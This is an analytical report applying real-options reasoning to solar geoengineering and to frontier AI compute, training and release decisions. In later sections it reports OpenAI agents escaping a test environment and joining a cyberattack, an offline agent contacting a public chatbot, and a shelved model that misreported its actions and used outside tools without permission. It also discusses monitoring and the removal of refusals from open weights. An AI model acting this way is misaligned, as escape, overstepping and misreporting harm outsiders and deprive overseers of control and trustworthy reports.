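Private money is now a larger part of the field. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the start-up Stardust wants governments as its customers. Its investors will earn a return only if some government buys the technology, which gives the company an interest in how the research turns out. Make Sunsets, which releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits", is in a weaker financial position, with 13 months of cash left in December 2026 (Kloosterman 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*).

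Because the method is cheap, people have also worried that one country or a rich individual could start using it alone. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) features the work of a researcher who thinks rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. Competition between states may be a more realistic concern. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage, while rules lag behind.

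Researchers have become more willing to discuss solar geoengineering openly. A few years ago, hundreds of them signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of research on it. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes the summit as a hesitant coming-out party for a field still divided over money, governance and use.

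Two former insiders said in September that policymakers in the United States and the European Union were considering solar geoengineering but were not ready to say so publicly (Hiar, 2026, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*). Several American states have moved against solar geoengineering, with Tennessee banning it in 2024 and Florida in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argues against bans on research, and in November the Federation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) praised Alaska for moving away from a ban and towards permits with close oversight.

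Britain is funding research through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. The projects ARIA announced in 2025 included a few small outdoor experiments. The programme also funds research on how governments might decide about the technology. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology or who would control it. In two ARIA-funded studies, politics and strategic competition tended to outweigh climate concerns in negotiations, and participants often overlooked scientific experts. If real negotiations went the same way, good evidence from a staged programme might have little influence on whether the cooling began.

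## Buying compute and training a frontier model

A small trial of solar geoengineering would reveal little about how full deployment would affect the monsoon. AI developers can learn more from small tests, because cheap training runs can predict one property of a far more expensive model very accurately. But that property is only loosely related to what the model will be able to do, how dangerous it will be and what customers will pay for it. Developers also have to secure the chips long before they know exactly what they will train on them.

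### Chips first, then a training run

A company that wants to train a frontier model makes two commitments. It first secures computing power, or compute, either by buying chips and building data centres or by signing long contracts with companies that own them. Later it commits part of that compute to a training run that lasts weeks or months.

The first commitment comes early, because a buyer has to guess its compute needs years ahead. In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov expected data centre owners to take until 2029 to install most units of an Nvidia system announced for 2027.

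Money spent on the building, the power lines and the cooling is mostly sunk, because nobody can move them. The company can reuse the chips for a different model or to serve customers, or it can rent or sell them, but they lose value quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. At that rate, a chip bought for $100 is worth at most about $74 after one year and $41 after three, unless new chips are scarce.

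The resale price also depends on why the company is selling. If its own model failed, competitors will probably want the chips. If customers everywhere turn out to want less AI, every owner will be selling at once, and the price will be lowest when the company most needs the money.

A company that buys chips learns what a data centre costs to build but gets little evidence of whether the model will be any good.

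A training run produces much more evidence, and less of its cost has to be sunk. It uses up electricity and chip time, but the chips remain afterward. Developers save copies of the model as it trains, so they can stop and later resume from the last copy. A finished model may be useful even if the company decides not to sell it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* discusses a claim that Anthropic withheld a large model so it could use it to improve smaller ones.

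Individual runs have also been cheaper than many people assumed. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Mollick's account as quoted on Willison's blog. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that "most" allows the largest models to have used more.

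Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, renting them for $2 an hour and achieving 40% of their maximum speed. The run takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in a month, but buying that many at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. If the company buys the cluster and the run fails, it loses a month of the cluster's working life, but if it has misjudged how much compute it needs, it may lose a large part of the $3 billion.

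### What small runs predict

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and researchers call its average error the loss. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as solving science problems or writing code.

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as compute increases. The curve is often close to

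$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

where *C* is the compute and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The developer estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from small runs. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and described the result in its 2023 technical report. It used runs with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted the final loss accurately. At the same ratio, the largest test for a $600 million run would cost $60,000.

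None of the energy technologies in the earlier cases had such a cheap and accurate test. A utility would have learned almost nothing about the cost of a full-size nuclear plant by building one at one ten-thousandth of the size.

Small runs are less reliable for choosing between training methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A developer who tried it only at the smaller size might reject it.

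A more serious limitation is that loss is a poor guide to ability once developers add reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect what the model learns in the second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

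| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on an index of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. It gained 10 points over GPT-4o from better pretraining, while o3 gained 22 with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

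Loss is also a poor predictor of what customers will pay. In late 2024, Understanding AI argued that OpenAI would have released its large new model, code-named Orion, if it had been dramatically better than existing models. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at a high price, and withdrew it from its developer service within five months. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses OpenAI's loss figures to show that pretraining was still improving. This is consistent with the earlier disappointment, because a model can be measurably better at predicting text without being worth its price.

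### Forecasting abilities

Researchers have tried to predict models' abilities more directly, with mixed results. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale, and found that it followed a predictable curve in only 39% of cases.

Other forecasts extend trends over time. In early 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. They then used release dates to predict models' general strength, and general strength to predict their scores on specific tests. They expected the best AI agents to solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by the start of 2026. The best published score by then was about 81%, although they had warned that their forecast might be too cautious.

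A single test soon becomes too easy, which makes long-term trends hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that share no tests, and uses that scale to forecast future models. But a trend can change without warning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar scale began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated the models of late 2025.

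Pretraining loss later had a similar break in its trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 of its models. The losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed more than five years to get from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76, but it took less than two.

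This was a failure of forecasting from dates, and it isn't evidence that small runs had stopped predicting the results of larger ones. A developer with a better training method can test it in small runs and estimate a new curve. Outsiders see only the finished models, so they have to forecast from dates, which is less reliable.

Some forecasters also try to model the causes of progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) predict the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. They assume that task length and compute have grown at constant rates since 2019, but Epoch AI reports that growth in task length sped up by 40% in October 2024.

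Dangerous abilities are particularly hard to forecast. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyberattack risk in its safety framework. The company was already developing the model when this evidence came.

### Starting now or waiting a year

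A developer faces both of Pindyck's kinds of uncertainty. It has to train a model to find out what the model can do after reinforcement learning, but chip prices, regulations and other companies' published methods change whether or not it trains anything. Uncertainty about demand is a mix of the two, because the developer can watch customers use existing models but can't be sure what they will pay for a new ability until it exists.

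If training will resolve an uncertainty, a developer has a reason to start, provided that it can stop after bad news. If the uncertainty will resolve with time, the developer has a reason to wait, and for AI the gain from waiting is unusually large. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarises an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year.

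Suppose a company can train a model now for $600 million. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, it could then train an equally good model for $100 million. Starting now is better only if having the model a year earlier is worth more than the extra $500 million, or about $42 million a month. This leaves out discounting and any change in chip prices.

Other estimates of efficiency growth give different thresholds. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) mentions an older estimate of 3× per year and argues for a figure between 16× and 60×. A critic in its forum discussion objected that a few models drove this result because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

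| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost of matching the model after a year | What the year's lead must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $200 million | $400 million |
| 6 times | $100 million | $500 million |
| 16 times | $38 million | $562 million |
| 60 times | $10 million | $590 million |

The disagreement matters less to this decision than it seems, because waiting can save at most the original $600 million. The company has more to gain from estimating the value of a lead accurately than from resolving the disagreement.

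A developer should also consider delays shorter than a year. If the model would earn $60 million a month, waiting a year would lose $720 million in earnings and save only $500 million on the run, so starting now is better than waiting a year. But if the cost of the run falls sixfold a year, it drops by about $83 million in the first month, which is more than the $60 million lost by waiting that month. Waiting a little under three months is best. The run would then cost about $402 million and the delay would lose about $161 million in earnings, for a total of $563 million, compared with $600 million for starting now. Starting immediately is best only if the model would earn more than about $90 million a month.

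Companies often feel they cannot wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that OpenAI could have spent another year preparing a larger GPT-5 but was under intense market pressure to release something better.

The example assumes the sixfold gain, but researchers have to discover the better methods. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven recent growth in capabilities more than compute had. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that McCandlish also gave algorithms much of the credit. This seems to favour waiting, but Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

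Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress in software is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

In this model, doubling the compute available for experiments speeds up progress by about 37%, even with the same amount of research labour. So a company may have good reason to buy chips now but delay its largest training run, using the chips to run experiments and serve customers until then. Few cheaper methods would be developed if every company stopped experimenting and waited for them.

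### When a long run should have started later

Waiting to start training can produce a better model by the same date. A longer training run gets more chip time, but it has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. Beyond a certain length, the developer would do better to start later.

Epoch AI estimated this length on the assumption that algorithms improve 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times. Suppose the finishing date is fixed and the developer cannot change its chips or methods during the run. If the run lasts *L* years and the combined yearly growth rate is *g*, the useful compute is proportional to

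$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. With Epoch AI's figures, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

If two training runs finish on the same day with the same budget for chips at any one time, one lasting 8.6 months achieves about 15% more useful compute than one lasting 14 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the best length falls to 5.7 months.

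Training times at the frontier have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expected them to reach the limit around May 2027 if that growth continued, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once they reached the limit, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

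The formula assumes that methods stay fixed during a run. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, and a developer that could also change its algorithms midway would have less reason to start late. The formula also fixes the finishing date, so it leaves out the earnings a company loses by finishing later.

### How much compute to buy

A company with too little compute turns away customers or delays research, and one with too much has to sell or rent out the excess at a loss. Suppose a unit of compute costs 10. It earns 16 if the company needs it and fetches 4 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of needing the unit, buying it is worth

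16*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − 10

This is positive when *p* is above 0.5, so the company should keep buying until the probability that it will need the next unit falls to 0.5. If spare chips were worth nothing, it should stop sooner, at 0.625.

OpenAI's leader has emphasised the risk of having too little compute, while Anthropic's has emphasised the risk of having too much. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. It expected to end that year with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion and hoped to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. Altman thought OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and said it might sell some capacity to others.

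Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed the danger of buying too much compute in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that if Anthropic bought enough to support a trillion dollars of revenue and earned only 800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so a forecast that was wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company.

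The simple rule above supports Altman if demand is likely to be high and spare chips keep their value. But it treats every lost dollar the same, even though losses large enough to bankrupt a company also end its later opportunities. A company that relies on borrowed money or long contracts should therefore buy less than the rule suggests and pay extra for flexibility, such as shorter contracts or the right to cancel.

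A company that buys too much compute can expect to find other buyers for it only if the market as a whole is still growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. That suggests strong demand, but it also means an owner of old chips has to compete with a lot of new supply.

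Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a company has bought compute wisely, because they don't know how it divides that compute between experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this breakdown, along with other measures of their progress.

### A real-options model of AGI

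In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) applied real options analysis to the whole effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they contrast with "narrow" AI. They asked how long a company or government agency should keep funding research before launching a product.

In their model, research costs a constant amount *C* each year. After *T* years, with interest at rate *r*, the total cost is

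$$I(T) = \frac{C\,(e^{rT} - 1)}{r}$$

The developer could launch what it has at any moment. The profit it would earn by doing so changes only in sudden jumps. Breakthroughs raise it, while backlashes such as new regulations or technical dead ends lower it. After the launch, actual profits also change in random jumps.

The developer should launch once the expected value of future profits reaches

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\,I(T)$$

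where *β* is greater than 1 and depends on how large and frequent the jumps are during research. If *β* is 2, the profits must be worth twice the accumulated cost. The extra amount compensates the developer for giving up the option to keep improving the product.

Let *p* be the chance that a jump is a breakthrough and *q* the chance that it is a backlash. The expected time until launch is finite only if *p* times the average breakthrough is larger than *q* times the average backlash. If 40% of jumps are breakthroughs averaging 3 in size and 60% are backlashes averaging 1, each jump adds 0.6 on average. If backlashes average 2 instead, the average change is zero and the expected wait is infinite.

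More frequent or larger jumps can bring the launch forward or delay it, depending on whether the good jumps outweigh the bad. A developer may also release an early version despite possible safety risks if the prospects after launch are good.

Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, leaving it to governments and very large companies such as Google or Alibaba. This does not follow from their mathematics alone, because the equations also allow a short, cheap project, and Gries and Naudé use no data on costs or breakthroughs.

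The model also leaves out much of what makes AI investment possible. In the model, the developer earns nothing before the launch, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have sold a series of AI models and used each to attract money for the next. The model also assumes that spending more does not make breakthroughs more likely, that the developer has no small training runs to guide its research, and that no rivals respond to its choices.

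The formula also treats past spending oddly. The required value rises with *I*(*T*), as if the developer paid for all its research on launch day. With an interest rate of 5%, a developer would demand about 2.6 times as much after 20 years as after 10. The formula makes sense for deciding whether to begin the project, but a developer that used it to choose the launch date would delay a profitable product because of sunk costs.

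### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

The developer Gries and Naudé describe stops when the product no longer looks profitable, but OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026 because models still in development had acted outside the company's control.

In July, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed testing environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the attack and later disclosures that agents had also reached government websites and leaked users' private images. Besides wasting compute, a failed training run can therefore harm outsiders before the developer has released anything, and stopping the run doesn't undo lasting harm.

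OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. This was staged funding, with small runs used to test safety as well as performance. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused great expense and delay in its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the compute needed to operate the monitored models.

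Despite the improvements, on 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break through its own defences. The pause ended on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for every stage from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains its models without an internet connection. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work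 stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Under the August rule, staff were to pause suspicious activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI could stop and resume far more easily than the builders of a nuclear plant. It kept its chips and its saved models, and lost mainly time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a rival that started a run eleven days later could match OpenAI's with about 5% less compute. That disadvantage is real, but small compared with scrapping a half-built reactor.

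The company also decided for itself when the evidence was good enough to continue, and the September escape showed that its first judgement had been wrong. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that none cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

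A limit on loss would be easier to check than a general promise to be careful, and a developer could use small runs to predict when it was likely to reach the limit. But Kaplan objected that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Developers could also change their measured loss by adjusting their training data or the format of the test. The limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to oaoage, Anthropic would add measures of overall ability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

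## Releasing a model: hosted access or open weights

A developer can pause a training run and resume it later. Once the model is finished, the developer has to decide whether and how to release it. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and people use it over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, so the release is permanent.

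### What a developer can take back

A developer that hosts a model can refuse some requests, ban a user, change the model overnight or withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A developer loses these controls once people have downloaded the weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but users can remove the refusals with further training. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that whoever runs the model becomes responsible for access controls, logging and monitoring, which a criminal will leave out. Some open models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next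 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Hosting is only partly reversible. If a criminal has used a hosted model to break into a hospital's computers, closing the account won't recover the stolen records. If the model has explained a new method of attack, people can share that method without access to the model. Other developers can also train their own models on its answers, which remain available after the model is withdrawn.

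Hosted models also become hard to withdraw as users come to depend on them. When OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected to losing GPT-4o that the company restored it for paying customers within days. This is a mild case of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. A company that had built its products on a model would find it much harder to switch.

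Some developers have tried to share weights with a limited group. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. A developer that shares weights this way has to trust every recipient not to leak them.

### The reversibility premium

Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that people will discover a serious misuse of a model after its release. The misuse costs 500 if the developer can't withdraw the model and 100 if it can. The expected loss is 50 with open weights and 10 with hosting, so open release must offer 40 more in benefits to be the better choice. This is the reversibility premium:

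$$p\,(L_{\text{open}} - L_{\text{hosted}}) = 0.1 \times (500 - 100) = 40$$

The premium depends on how much withdrawal would reduce the loss. If the loss had reached 300 before the developer noticed the misuse, the premium would be only 20. The formula also assumes that misuse is equally likely with hosted access and open weights. If the absence of safeguards raised the probability to 0.15 for open weights, the expected losses would be 75 for open weights and 10 for hosted access, and the premium would rise to 65.

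Now suppose that open release offers 60 more in benefits than hosting. It clears the premium of 40, so it is better than hosting the model permanently. But the developer could also host the model first and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong. Suppose this delay costs a quarter of the extra benefits, leaving 45, and the trial reveals any serious misuse that is going to happen. Leaving out the benefits that hosting also provides, the three choices are worth:

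- Host permanently: −0.1 × 100 = −10
- Publish the weights now: 60 − 0.1 × 500 = 10
- Host first, then publish if there is no serious misuse: 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 100 = 30.5

Hosting first is best because the developer can use what it learns before taking the irreversible step. The last two choices differ by 20.5, which is an option value like the one Dixit and Pindyck calculated for the factory.

A hosted trial probably won't reveal every kind of misuse. Some kinds require changing the weights, which hosted users can't do, and the developer's safeguards will block others. If the trial revealed only half of the serious misuse, hosting first would be worth 12.75, barely more than publishing the weights now. The trial would have to reveal at least about 42% of the serious misuse to be worth the delay.

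### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights say outside researchers need them. A researcher with the weights can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. With hosted access, she can usually study only the model's answers, and the developer may change or retire the model before anyone checks her results.

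Supporters of open weights also want more competition. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model with a permissive licence can do a task. Many companies can then host the same model and compete on price, and customers can adapt it to their needs without asking the developer. Open weights also make collaboration easier, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

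Another argument for open weights is resilience. A hospital or security team with data it cannot send to an outside company can run an open model on its own computers, and can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or loses interest. These users benefit because nobody can recall the weights. The example counts irreversibility only as a risk, so an analyst should also count this benefit of open release.

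The last argument is that open release adds little risk if people can already get similar help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They also found that for many kinds of misuse, there was not yet enough research to estimate this risk. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren applied similar reasoning to restrictions on hosted models. He argued that as open models catch up, it matters less who may use Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities.

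### How long holding back matters

If a developer keeps its weights private, people who want an equally capable open model must wait for someone else to release one. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its combined index of abilities.

Open models lag further behind the frontier in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on its cybersecurity index. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly earlier models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

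The estimates also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may be because some developers train their models on material resembling the public tests, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

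In the invented example, suppose the extra loss of 400 from open release builds up evenly over four years, and that an equally dangerous open model appears after one of these lags and causes the same harm from then on. The developer's own release then adds only the harm that occurs during the lag.

| Time until a similar open model appears | Extra loss if misuse occurs | Reversibility premium |
|---|---|---|
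| Never within four years | 400 | 40 |
| 10 months | 83 | 8.3 |
| 6.5 months | 54 | 5.4 |
| 4 months | 33 | 3.3 |

The argument about marginal risk also applies to benefits, because the other open model would bring most of those too. If the extra benefit of 60 builds up evenly over the same four years, a lag of 6.5 months reduces it to about 8.1. Open release is still better by the same ratio as before. A short lag therefore makes the decision less important without making open release more attractive, unless the benefits and harms arrive at different times.

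Much of the harm from hacking may come early, before defenders have fixed the weaknesses a new model can find. If half of the 400 occurred in the first four months, the premium would be at least 20 even with a four-month lag. The benefits to research would probably arrive more slowly. For such a model, holding back for six months could prevent a lot of harm, provided defenders use the time.

The argument also depends on what other developers do. A company can reasonably say that its release changes little if better open models already exist, but not if its model would become the best open one, because the release would then shorten the lag between hosted and open models. If several developers each release a dangerous model because they expect another to do so, such models may become available only because of those expectations.

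### Staged release since GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a version about a quarter of the full size in May, one about half the full size in August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

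OpenAI couldn't take back any version it released, but releasing the smaller ones first limited the possible harm while OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. The lack of evidence of misuse was less informative, because a developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The delay could also help only until someone else released a similar model. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, which they estimated would cost others about $50,000 in computing to reproduce.

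OpenAI released the next model, GPT-3, only through hosted access in 2020. One reason it gave was that it could not adjust access to an open model if people found harmful uses for it. The same reasoning underlies the reversibility premium.

Before OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, it tried to find out what an attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the tests. The team trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

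OpenAI then compared the altered model with closed and open models. It was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI therefore had evidence about both the total and the marginal risk before it published anything.

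This is a much better test than watching a hosted model, because it includes misuse that requires changing the weights. But it covers only the training methods available at the time, and attackers can try better ones on the same weights for years. Additional training can make a model much more capable. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting security flaws, according to the *GLM-5.3* model card. Its hacking ability also grew faster than Z.ai had expected. An attacker would have fewer resources than Z.ai, though the cost of such training is likely to fall.

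Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's hacking scores and used the delay to test it with vetted security partners and strengthen its safeguards. It then released the weights under a licence that lets people use and modify them freely.

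Two weeks is about 7% of the lag that Epoch AI measured. The head start gave the partners some time to find and repair weaknesses, but later evidence suggests that a short head start can't remove the main danger. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fixes are public before they reach users, so every update creates a new opportunity for attack. Longer preparation would help only if software makers used it to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

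Developers can release a hosted model to one group of users at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained to work on long tasks had failed in ways the company's tests had missed when a limited group of staff used it. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. Staff use was a real trial that the company could end without taking anything away from outside users. But a trial inside the company can still harm outsiders, as OpenAI's escaped agents did that month.

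### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's reviews

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's earlier suspicion that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability. No previous OpenAI model had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model with stronger safeguards, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, in October.

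On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In an interview reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

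OpenAI could have withdrawn a hosted model later, but these faults would have made the model's actions hard to reverse, which weakens the case for releasing it and watching. An agent that exceeds its instructions may delete files or send messages before anyone notices, and an agent that misreports its actions delays the discovery. In the invented example, both faults would bring the loss from hosting closer to the loss from a release that could not be withdrawn.

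Shelving the model, by contrast, was easy to reverse. OpenAI kept it and could have released it later or applied what it had learned to the next one. According to Zeff, OpenAI chose to focus on making future models safer and expects them to be even more capable.

OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI concentrates on keeping the model inside a closed environment. Before and during staff use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For public release, it also has to protect against deliberate misuse by a very large number of people.

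The earlier cases showed that sponsors often continue projects after bad news, so the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling it. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it still had a strong new product to sell. Cancelling a model after a review would be harder if a rival had just taken the lead and OpenAI had nothing else to offer. Zeff calls the decision rare, and OpenAI itself sets the standard a model must meet. How much a passed test proves is a separate problem, and it is most serious for models that people may be unable to correct later.

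### A model of small updates and major releases

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) uses real options theory to try to explain why AI companies seem to alternate between quiet periods, runs of small updates and occasional major releases.

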